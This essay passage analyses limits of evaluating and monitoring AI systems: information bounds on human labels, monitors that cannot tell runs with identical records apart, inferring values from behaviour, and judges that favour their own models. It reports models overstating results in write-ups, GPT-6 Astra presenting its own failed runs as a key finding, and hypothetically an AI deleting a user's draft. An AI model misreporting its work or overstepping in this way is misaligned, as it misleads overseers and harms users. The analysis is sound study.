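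The bound also assumes that the publicly available context contains no information about which target is right. It therefore doesn't apply to proofs and sums, where the context determines the answer, or to a model that has learned from pretraining what people usually want. If pretraining narrows 1,024 possibilities to 32, the floor in the first example disappears.

### When more labels help

Cao concludes that more labels alone can't take a model below the floor. This is correct in the paper's setup, but that setup is narrower than the conclusion suggests. For each target, the learner sees the context and one human judgment. The training set may have a million labels, but each is for a different, newly drawn target. The learner can use those labels to learn how people turn their values into ratings, but it still gets only one rating, carrying 4 bits, for each new target.

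A person's taste in reports is usually more stable than this. If it stays the same between ratings, each rating adds evidence about the same target. According to Scarlett and Cevher, when judgments are independent once the target is fixed, together they provide at most the sum of the information each provides alone. Two ratings could therefore carry up to 8 bits, and three could carry up to 12, which is more than the 10 bits needed.

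The floor shows only what the inequality permits, so it is worth calculating what happens with a particular source. Take the one that names a target and is right half the time:

| Judgments of the same target | Fano's floor on the error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 10% | 50% |
| 3 | None | 37.5% |
| 10 | None | About 1% |

A second label for the same target doesn't reduce the error rate, just as a second judge doesn't when both are right 80% of the time. With ten labels, the right target almost always comes up more often than any other. Collecting ten labels for one target can therefore reduce error in a way that spreading a million labels over a million targets can't.

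The improvement depends on the judgments having independent errors and the same target. Pooling ratings from different people reduces some errors but can combine different targets. *Preference Learning in Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, 2023) points out that ratings may depend on facts about the annotators that are not in the reward model's input. If half the annotators are specialists who want detail and the other half want a summary, more ratings will give a more precise estimate of an average that suits neither group.

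Repeating the ratings also fails to tell two targets apart if both would produce the same ratings equally often. For example, someone who doesn't care about subtle errors may rate every report the same as someone who cares about them but can't spot them.

### Two situations with the same record

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of this point that doesn't use probabilities. A monitor has to decide whether an AI system has kept to its goal, using only the system's record of inputs, outputs and logs. Suppose two runs leave identical records, but the system kept to its goal in only one of them. The monitor has the same input both times, so it gives the same verdict and is wrong about one of the runs. Adding monitors that read the same record doesn't help, and neither does unlimited computation, since the proof puts no limit on it.

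Their example is a citation. An entry in a reference list gives authors, a title, a journal and a year, and it would look the same whether or not the paper existed. Someone who reads only the citing paper can't tell whether the cited paper exists, but a search of the literature can settle it. Li, Liu and colleagues cite an audit which found that early in 2026 about one biomedical paper in 277 cited a work that doesn't exist.

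They also prove that added information is enough when any two cases that still look alike deserve the same verdict. A search of an incomplete index can fail this condition, because it may return nothing for either an invented paper or a real one that the index omits. A language model may recognise a famous paper from its pretraining and so tell the two cases apart, but it couldn't recognise a paper published after its training ended.

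The result rules out a perfect monitor, but a monitor can still be right most of the time. If 99 out of 100 plausible entries are real, a checker that accepts all of them is right 99% of the time, though it never catches a fake. Li, Liu and colleagues also accept that someone has to show that such a pair of situations exists for a given system. No such pair exists for a computer-checked proof.

### Standards that someone has to choose

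The same paper makes a stronger claim, that human judgment is an "ineliminable structural requirement" of AI systems that serve human purposes. The argument about records doesn't support this, because a database can supply the missing information about a citation without anyone's judgment. The claim depends instead on the point that setting or changing a goal requires the authority to do so, whereas clarifying what someone already intends supplies information.

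Suppose a medical journal hasn't decided whether to accept trials with fewer than fifty participants. A model that has read the editors' past decisions might predict this one with 95% confidence. But until the editors decide, an evaluator has no rule to apply. Even a correct prediction doesn't put a rule into force, and more information about the editors would only improve the prediction.

Li, Liu and colleagues give a legal case in which the difference mattered. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, although the airline didn't allow retroactive claims. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal rejected the argument.

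People must authorise the purposes of any system that serves human purposes, almost by definition. The chain can still do a great deal. Once the editors have chosen a minimum of fifty participants, a program can apply it to every submission. The editors may also delegate the choice of other standards, provided they can take that decision back.

### Telling values from mistakes

For preferences, even a complete record may not be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person's behaviour as the product of two things: a reward function R, which represents what the person values, and a planner p, which turns those values into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, where

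p(R) = π

They prove that for any behaviour π and any values, some planner produces π from those values. The proof uses a planner that always produces π, whatever the values are. An observer who knew what a person would do in every situation would therefore still not know what the person values.

Suppose a rater approves a report with a wrong sum on page 31. The rater may value accuracy but have missed the mistake. They may not care about sums and have judged the report as they intended. Or they may want inaccurate reports but be so confused that they always do the opposite of what they want, so they approved this one because it was mostly accurate. With suitable details, all three explanations predict the same ratings forever.

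Armstrong and Mindermann show that the third account, though absurd, can't be rejected the way scientists normally reject absurd explanations, by choosing a simpler one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the values together. The program for an account in which the person values doing exactly what they do is little longer than a description of the behaviour. Reversing both the values and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so a sensible account and its opposite are about equally simple.

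A sensible account is probably long, because it has to specify the size of every bias, and biases are irregular. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about length as a conjecture, with arguments but no proof. The results about simplicity also hold only for a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest.

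Economists have a related problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews results, going back to 1993, showing that more than one combination of preferences, beliefs and concern for the future can explain the same choices. In some situations, though, a researcher can treat the preferences as known. For example, a researcher can safely assume that a player serving in a competitive match wants to win, and can then use the player's choices as evidence about their beliefs.

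### Replies to Armstrong and Mindermann

Most replies accept the theorem and add assumptions of this kind. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student may have underestimated the work, as most people would conclude, but the same behaviour fits a student who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later, or one who enjoys writing through the night. An AI system that believed the student enjoyed this might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

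Shah and colleagues tried two ways to exclude such readings. One was to assume that people are fairly good at getting what they want. The other was to learn a person's biases from tasks where the observer already knows what the person wants, then infer their values on other tasks. With simulated agents that moved around a grid, learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones. But the neural network modelled the agents' planning so inaccurately that its errors outweighed the benefit.

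Another approach relies on people making fewer mistakes as they practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that an observer can infer the preferences of such learners in some cases and that no guarantee is possible in others.

A bias can even help an observer who knows what it is. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person has to move near a hole, with a larger reward on one side and a smaller one on the other. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so the observer learns nothing about their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer that they prefer it.

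Experiments can separate some kinds of bias from the facts of a person's environment. In *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026), simulated users repeatedly choose between options that succeed or fail, and learn from the results. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, and a biased user recognizes every success but mistakes a fifth of the failures for successes. To that user, the option appears to succeed 60% of the time. The user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option really succeeds 60% of the time, so an observer who sees only their choices can never tell them apart. In simulations, every classifier the researchers tried was right about 50% of the time.

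The observer can test for confirmation bias by making an option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user soon abandons the option, while a strongly biased one discounts the failures and keeps choosing it. About sixteen forced failures were enough to tell the two apart roughly 95% of the time. The test can miss a bias that doesn't depend on what the user already believes. Biechy and colleagues consider that many failures far too disruptive for real use, and write that nobody should fabricate outcomes for real users.

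This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, whose theorem already assumes the observer has the results of every possible experiment. Biechy and colleagues get further because they assume that both kinds of user want successes and learn in a particular way. Asking people what they want also requires assuming that they mostly know what they want and mostly report it honestly, because their answers are behaviour too.

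Most of us make such assumptions without noticing, and we often agree about who has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share some "normative assumptions", beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Novels, court judgments and advice columns contain millions of human opinions about other people's motives and errors, so a model trained on them may well have picked up these assumptions. The practical problem may therefore be much smaller than the theorem suggests, at least where people agree. But the chain would have got the assumptions from people through pretraining, not from the rater's behaviour.

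### What people would want on reflection

On a more optimistic view, a chain can use what people already accept to work out much of what they would want on reflection. Someone may approve of a rule without noticing that something they do every week breaks it. A later evaluator might deduce that before they do, without further information.

This requires a good record of what the person accepts, and those commitments have to settle the case. They often don't, because they conflict. Suppose a hospital manager believes that her hospital should treat everyone who would benefit, that nobody should wait more than a month, and that spending shouldn't rise. With the present staff, she can have any two of these but not all three. Logic can show that the commitments conflict, but not which one she should give up. If she is equally likely to give up any of them, her decision supplies log₂ 3 (about 1.58)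 bits of information that nobody could calculate from the three statements.

Her views about her own views might resolve the conflict. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes a proposal of this kind, which starts with simple preferences, such as preferring A to B, each tied to the way the person was thinking at the time. It sorts them into levels, with preferences about preferences above ordinary ones, and combines them from the top down, updating the procedure after each level. The result is a single function that scores whole histories of the world. If the manager thinks that patients' needs should always outrank budgets, such a procedure can drop the limit on spending. If she has no such view, the designer's rule for breaking ties will decide, so the missing bits will come from the designer.

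Someone also has to specify what counts as reflection. The result may depend on how long it lasts, which arguments the person hears and in what order. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a survey experiment in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. In another study, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after researchers argued for one of the answers. If different orders lead to different conclusions, "what she would want on reflection" has no single answer until someone chooses an order. If a month of reflection would include meeting patients, part of the result also depends on what those patients would tell her.

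Philosophers disagree about what such reflection is meant to find. Moral realists believe that some claims about value are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If reason alone can discover these truths, ethics resembles mathematics, and a chain could in principle discover far more of them than the people it started from had. Constructivists believe that the right answer is the one a suitable process of reflection would produce. A chain could compute that answer if the process is definite enough, though people with different starting points may end up with different answers. Others hold that people partly create their values by choosing, so there is nothing to discover before the manager decides.

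Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as a case of David Hume's argument that facts about what is don't imply what ought to be. The optimists can accept this, because they start from commitments about what ought to be. Their position is plausible for consequences that a person would accept as soon as someone pointed them out, but much weaker for conflicts like the manager's, which remain after someone points them out.

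### Judging a medical plan

Most evaluations combine all these kinds of target. Suppose an AI system recommends surgery for a patient with a tumour, and a chain of evaluators has to judge the plan. The alternative is a drug that would give her six more years. Surgery would give her seven, but one patient in ten dies during the operation. The plan puts the average after surgery at 6.9 years. (All the figures are invented.)

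| Stage | What it takes | Surgery | Drug | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan as written | – | 6.9 years | 6 years | Surgery |
| Correct the multiplication | Computation | 6.3 years | 6 years | Surgery |
| Allow for a 30% chance that the tumour has spread | Computation | 5.5 years | 6 years | Drug |
| A scan finds that it hasn't spread | Observation | 6.3 years | 6 years | Surgery |
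| Attending a wedding is worth five years to the patient | Preference | 10.8 | 11 | Drug |

Ninety per cent of seven years is 6.3, so the plan contained a mistake, though not one that changes the recommendation. An evaluator then notices that test results in the patient's file imply a 30% chance that the tumour has spread. If it has, people who survive the operation live only four years, while the drug works equally well. This brings the average for surgery below six years. So far the evaluators have needed only the file, and a chain could in principle do all of this better than the doctor who first read the plan.

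A longer chain can't find out whether the tumour has spread. For that the evaluators need a scan.

After the scan, the patient mentions that her daughter is getting married in the spring. She is certain to live to see the wedding if she takes the drug, but has a 10% chance of missing it if she chooses surgery. Surgery gives her 0.3 more years on average, so it is the better choice only if the wedding is worth less to her than three years of life. The scan and the file don't show how much the wedding is worth to her. The last row of the table adds the value of the wedding to the years, in full for the drug and at 90% for surgery.

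The chain may still be able to help. If the patient told her doctor last year that she would never accept a one-in-ten risk of death for less than an extra year of life, an evaluator can work out that surgery does not meet her condition. She may have changed her mind, so someone should ask her. The chain could also predict her answer from the choices of similar patients, but the accuracy of such predictions can only be judged by comparing them with what patients actually choose.

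The hospital must decide whether to offer an operation with a 10% risk of death, and its rules may require a doctor to approve the plan. Li, Liu and colleagues argue that whoever signs needs adequate evidence, enough time and the power to refuse. They also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI systems working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A doctor's signature makes someone answerable for the plan, but a doctor who overrules the chain's arithmetic may well make the plan worse.

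## How to show that a chain has exceeded its base

Suppose a hospital compares a chain of evaluators with its doctors on 100 treatment plans, and each side has to decide whether each plan is sound. Someone who knew all the right answers could sort the results like this:

| Result | Plans |
|---|---|
| Both right | 74 |
| Only the chain right | 12 |
| Only the doctors right | 6 |
| Both wrong | 8 |

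The chain is right on 86 plans and the doctors on 80, so the chain is the better evaluator. But the hospital sees only that the two agree on 82 plans and disagree on 18, not that the chain is right on 12 of those 18 and the doctors on 6. If the 12 and the 6 were swapped, the doctors would be better, but the hospital's record would be the same, as with the real and invented citations.

Treating the doctors' verdicts as the truth wouldn't help, because if the chain learned to get the last 8 plans right as well, its score against those verdicts would fall from 82% to 74%.

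Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a general version of this. Suppose a judge marks several models on yes/no questions, and each model is right wherever the judge is right. The judge then ranks the models in reverse order, because each extra correct answer is one more disagreement with the judge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they used the answers of Llama 3 70B (79% of them right) as the answer key for ten leading models. The resulting ranking was badly scrambled, though not fully reversed.

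High agreement with experts doesn't prevent a judge from ranking models in the wrong order. A judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so even a 30-point lead could be entirely the judge's error. Leading models often differ by only a few points, and Dorner and colleagues calculate that agreement alone would have to exceed 99% for every model to guarantee the right order.

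### Evaluators with a common origin

The hospital would gain little by asking more models and trusting a verdict they all share if the models descend from the same base. Suppose three evaluators all repeat their base's mistakes on 15% of yes/no questions, and each errs independently on 6% of the rest. Each is right 80% of the time, and when all three agree they are right 82% of the time. Three unrelated evaluators with the same accuracy would be right 98% of the time when they agreed.

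Real models share many mistakes, as the fifteen tested on Colombian law did. The answer key can share them too if a model produced part of it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) compares AI judges with scores for 54 directories of code, but human experts scored only 15. A model calibrated on the experts' scores graded the other 39, so most of the measured agreement is between one model and another.

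Models may also favour their own work. Feedbagel's *Study Finds AI Hiring Tools Favor AI-Generated Resumes Over Human-Written Ones* summarises an experiment in which self-preference ranged from 67% to 82% across major models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who didn't. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability didn't reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

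A model that prefers its own answers may be right that they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) points out that most earlier studies used subjective tasks such as conversation and summarising, where it is hard to separate bias from quality. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, provides stronger evidence of bias. Hong tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. The models still preferred their own output to better human work.

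An experiment described in Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* seems to suggest the opposite, but it tested only the effect of author labels. Claude and Codex, coding agents from rival companies, graded 25 pieces of code with randomly assigned labels, and neither gave meaningfully higher grades to code labelled as its own company's. A model could ignore the label and still favour code written the way it would have written it.

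A later evaluator's own judgment that it has surpassed its base is weak evidence, and so is the same judgment from a closely related evaluator. Supporting the claim requires some verdicts from a source that makes different errors, and these verdicts are usually expensive.

### How many true labels a weaker judge can save

A developer might hope to collect a few true labels and have a cheap AI judge label the rest. Suppose the judge approves 90% of a model's 100,000 answers, and the developer has true labels for 400 of them. The judge approves 91% of those 400, but only 84% are right. Its approval rate on this sample is 7 points too high, so the developer lowers the accuracy estimate for all the answers from 90% to 83%.

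This correction removes the bias, but the 7-point estimate is uncertain because it comes from only 400 answers. More verdicts from the judge can't make it more certain. Dorner and colleagues prove that even with unlimited verdicts, and the best unbiased method of combining the two sources, the judge multiplies the value of the true labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. They also prove that ρ² is at most ½ if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the model answers correctly. The multiplier is then at most 2. A developer who would have needed 1,000 true labels without the judge still needs at least 500 with it.

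Counting mistakes shows where the ½ comes from. Suppose a model gets 100 of 10,000 answers wrong, and the judge makes at least 100 mistakes. If the judge catches 60 of the wrong answers, it misses 40, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 60 correct ones. Whatever number it catches, it raises at least that many false alarms, so at most half its flags are correct. For any judge whose flags are better than random, ρ² is at most the share of its flags that are correct times the share of errors it catches. The first share is at most ½ and the second is at most 1, so ρ² is at most ½.

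The best such judge would catch all 100 errors and wrongly flag 100 right answers. It would agree with the truth 99% of the time and make each true label as useful as 1.98 labels without the judge. A judge that approved everything would also agree with the truth 99% of the time, but it would not make the true labels any more useful.

This applies to a chain that has exceeded its base, because the base is now the weaker judge and the later evaluator is the model under test. As the chain improves, the base's verdicts become less useful as evidence of that improvement.

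In experiments, the savings were usually smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues replaced the answer key with one model's answers. On MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot replies, they replaced the experts with GPT-4. With yes/no verdicts, the multiplier stayed below 2, and often well below it on MMLU, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped a little. The multiplier then slightly exceeded 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged a model 5% less accurate than itself, but not when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5. These models date from 2024, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it judges.

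The limit of 2 doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 20. Many proposals for recursive evaluation depend on this generation-verification gap.

A developer can also learn more from a judge's verdicts by assuming more about the judge. If a judge is known to approve 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and it approves 76% of a new model's answers, the model must be right 80% of the time. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds error rates like these into its estimates, whereas Dorner and colleagues treat the judge as a black box. But the rates usually come from true labels on earlier models, and a new model may make mistakes that the judge is worse at spotting.

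The theorem also assumes that the developer picks the answers to label at random and wants to know one model's score. Finding out which of two evaluators is better takes fewer labels, because only their disagreements matter. In the hospital example, the chain is right in two-thirds of the disagreements. True answers to about 75 of these would give a 90% chance of showing that the chain is ahead, with a 5% risk of a false positive. The hospital would need about 420 plans to find that many disagreements. It would not learn how good either evaluator is, because both could be wrong where they agree.

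### Evidence for releasing answers unreviewed

An organisation may only need to know that an AI system is good enough to work without its experts, not that the system is better than they are. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, ask how many expert evaluations it takes to show that a system is good enough.

In one setup, a model answers a question and another scores the answer and suggests corrections, for up to ten rounds. The system releases the first answer that reaches a chosen score within a chosen number of rounds, and passes the question to a human expert if none does. The organisation using the system wants at most 5% of the released answers to be wrong.

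Before release, experts evaluate answers that the candidate rules would have released. A rule with a true error rate of 5% would have about a 10% chance of getting 45 answers in a row right, so a run that long would be enough to approve a single rule with 90% confidence. Some of the thirty combinations of score and round limit may look good by luck, so the method requires stronger evidence for each. It then chooses the approved rule that seems to release the most answers. If no rule passes, the experts continue to handle everything.

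The number of evaluations needed depends mainly on how far the true error rate is below the limit. Halving this margin roughly quadruples the number. In one simulation with a 10% limit, the method needed 600 evaluations when the true error rate was 5%, and 16,300 when it was 9%.

Cho and Sun prove that no method can avoid this dependence. They imagine two worlds in which the AI system gives the same answers and its verifier approves all of them. In one world, slightly fewer than 5% of the answers are wrong by the experts' standard, and in the other, slightly more. A good method must release answers in the first world and hold them back in the second.

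Running the AI system more often can't help distinguish the two worlds, since its output is the same in both. Only expert evaluations carry information about which world it is, and each carries very little when the two error rates are close. By the data processing inequality, the decision to release can't separate the two worlds better than those evaluations do. Remembering the answers already checked doesn't help either, because the errors are scattered at random over a huge number of tasks. Under the paper's inequality, 90% confidence and a 90% chance of approving a good system require at least about 220 evaluations if the true error rate is 2.5%, and about 1,560 if it is 4%.

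This is a worst case, because the verifier's scores are worthless in both worlds. An organisation that already knew its verifier was good could manage with fewer evaluations, but it would need some reason to believe that.

Cho and Sun tried the method on 8,495 questions about financial reports. Answers were right 53.6% of the time in the first round and 88.7% by the tenth, still short of the 95% required. For comparison, they tested simpler rules that release an answer after several high scores in a row.

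| Rule for releasing answers | Expert evaluations | Released | Errors among released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Sun's method | 1,000 | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| Cho and Sun's method | 3,000 | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| Cho and Sun's method | 5,000 | 24.17% | 1.20% |
| Three scores of at least 0.90 in a row | None | 86.90% | 8.17% |
| Five scores of at least 0.95 in a row | None | 76.90% | 5.72% |
| Three perfect scores in a row | None | 1.30% | 0% |

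The AI system was the same in every row. One rule, which releases the first answer to get a perfect score within ten rounds, always released 25% of answers with 1.2% errors. With 1,000 evaluations, the method had enough evidence to approve this rule in only 3 of 30 trials. With 5,000, it had enough in 29. The rise from 2.50% to 24.17% therefore came entirely from better evidence about a system that was already good enough.

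On a harder set of questions, the same rule had an error rate of about 1.5%, but it was never approved under the 5% limit, even with 800 evaluations.

Gathering evidence on this scale takes a lot of work. If an organisation performs 5,000 evaluations so that it can release a quarter of its answers without review, and reviewing an answer takes as much work as evaluating one, the skipped reviews make up for the evaluations after roughly 20,000 further tasks.

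No experts took part in the case study. The labels came from the benchmark's answer key, a revised grading program and a review assisted by Codex, with the researcher examining ambiguous cases. Cho and Sun also removed 377 questions whose answers they couldn't determine reliably, though such questions might matter most in real work. The guarantee covers only similar tasks and an unchanged system, so a new model needs new evaluations. The method can show that a system meets the experts' standard but cannot show that it exceeds that standard, because the experts' judgment defines what counts as right.

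### When nobody can label the hard cases

To show that a chain has surpassed every available expert, someone needs another source of right answers. Some answers become known later. For example, an evaluator can predict the results of drug trials and seal its predictions until the trials finish. But a single result is weak evidence. If the true chance of success is 70%, an evaluator that predicts 70% gains on average only 0.12 bits of evidence per trial over one that predicts 50%. It takes about 36 such trials to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the first evaluator is the better forecaster.

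Developers can avoid the wait by using a result that people already have but the model has never seen. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the models' write-ups overstated their results, which could have misled a judge who read nothing else. Tests like this go out of date quickly, though, and two newer models already knew about the method.

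A chain's success at forecasting shows little about how well it answers questions that never resolve, such as whether a trial was a fraud that nobody uncovered, or whether a hospital chose the right limit on risk.

Experiments can also settle questions that no rater could. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, reports that 35 of 322 proteins designed with GPT-6.2 attached to their targets in the laboratory. This result measures how well the proteins were designed, but the same experiment could test an evaluator that picked, beforehand, the 35 proteins it thought most likely to attach. A random pick of 35 would include about four that attach, so an evaluator that found fifteen would clearly have some skill. It might still be no good at predicting whether a protein is safe as a medicine. The experiment also can't identify good designs that nobody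 made.

Formal proofs offer a cleaner test because a computer can check them. But skill at judging proofs may not carry over to evidence that is incomplete or written to mislead. Testers can partly address this by planting errors, such as a changed figure in a report, so that they know what the evaluator should find. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

In another approach, called sandwiching, non-experts act as the base and experts' answers are treated as the truth. If non-experts with the chain's help come close to the experts, the chain has exceeded its base by a standard that the base couldn't apply. Experts can catch failures that others would miss. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of Epoch's tests in which GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its experimental runs couldn't return an answer. It then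 presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

The test's value depends on the experts and on what they are asked. *EuroExec* (2026), which uses experts to grade AI answers to executives' problems, acknowledges that another group of experts would produce different numbers. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, describes a study in which former journal editors usually preferred AI-written reviews of research papers to reviews by well-paid experts. This is good evidence that editors find the AI reviews more useful, but weaker evidence that the criticisms in them are correct.

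Sandwiching also makes the task easier. The experts know the answers, so their books and papers are probably in the model's pretraining data, and the chain may be passing on what they wrote. No such text exists for questions that experts can't answer. This help from published text is hard to remove, but testers can reduce the problem by using unpublished cases and by checking whether the chain's advantage shrinks as the gap between non-experts and experts grows.

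Results on one kind of task can be a poor guide to results on another, even when people can check both. Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's real work, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Before relying on a chain for tasks that nobody can check, a developer should therefore test whether its success carries over between several very different kinds of task that people can check.
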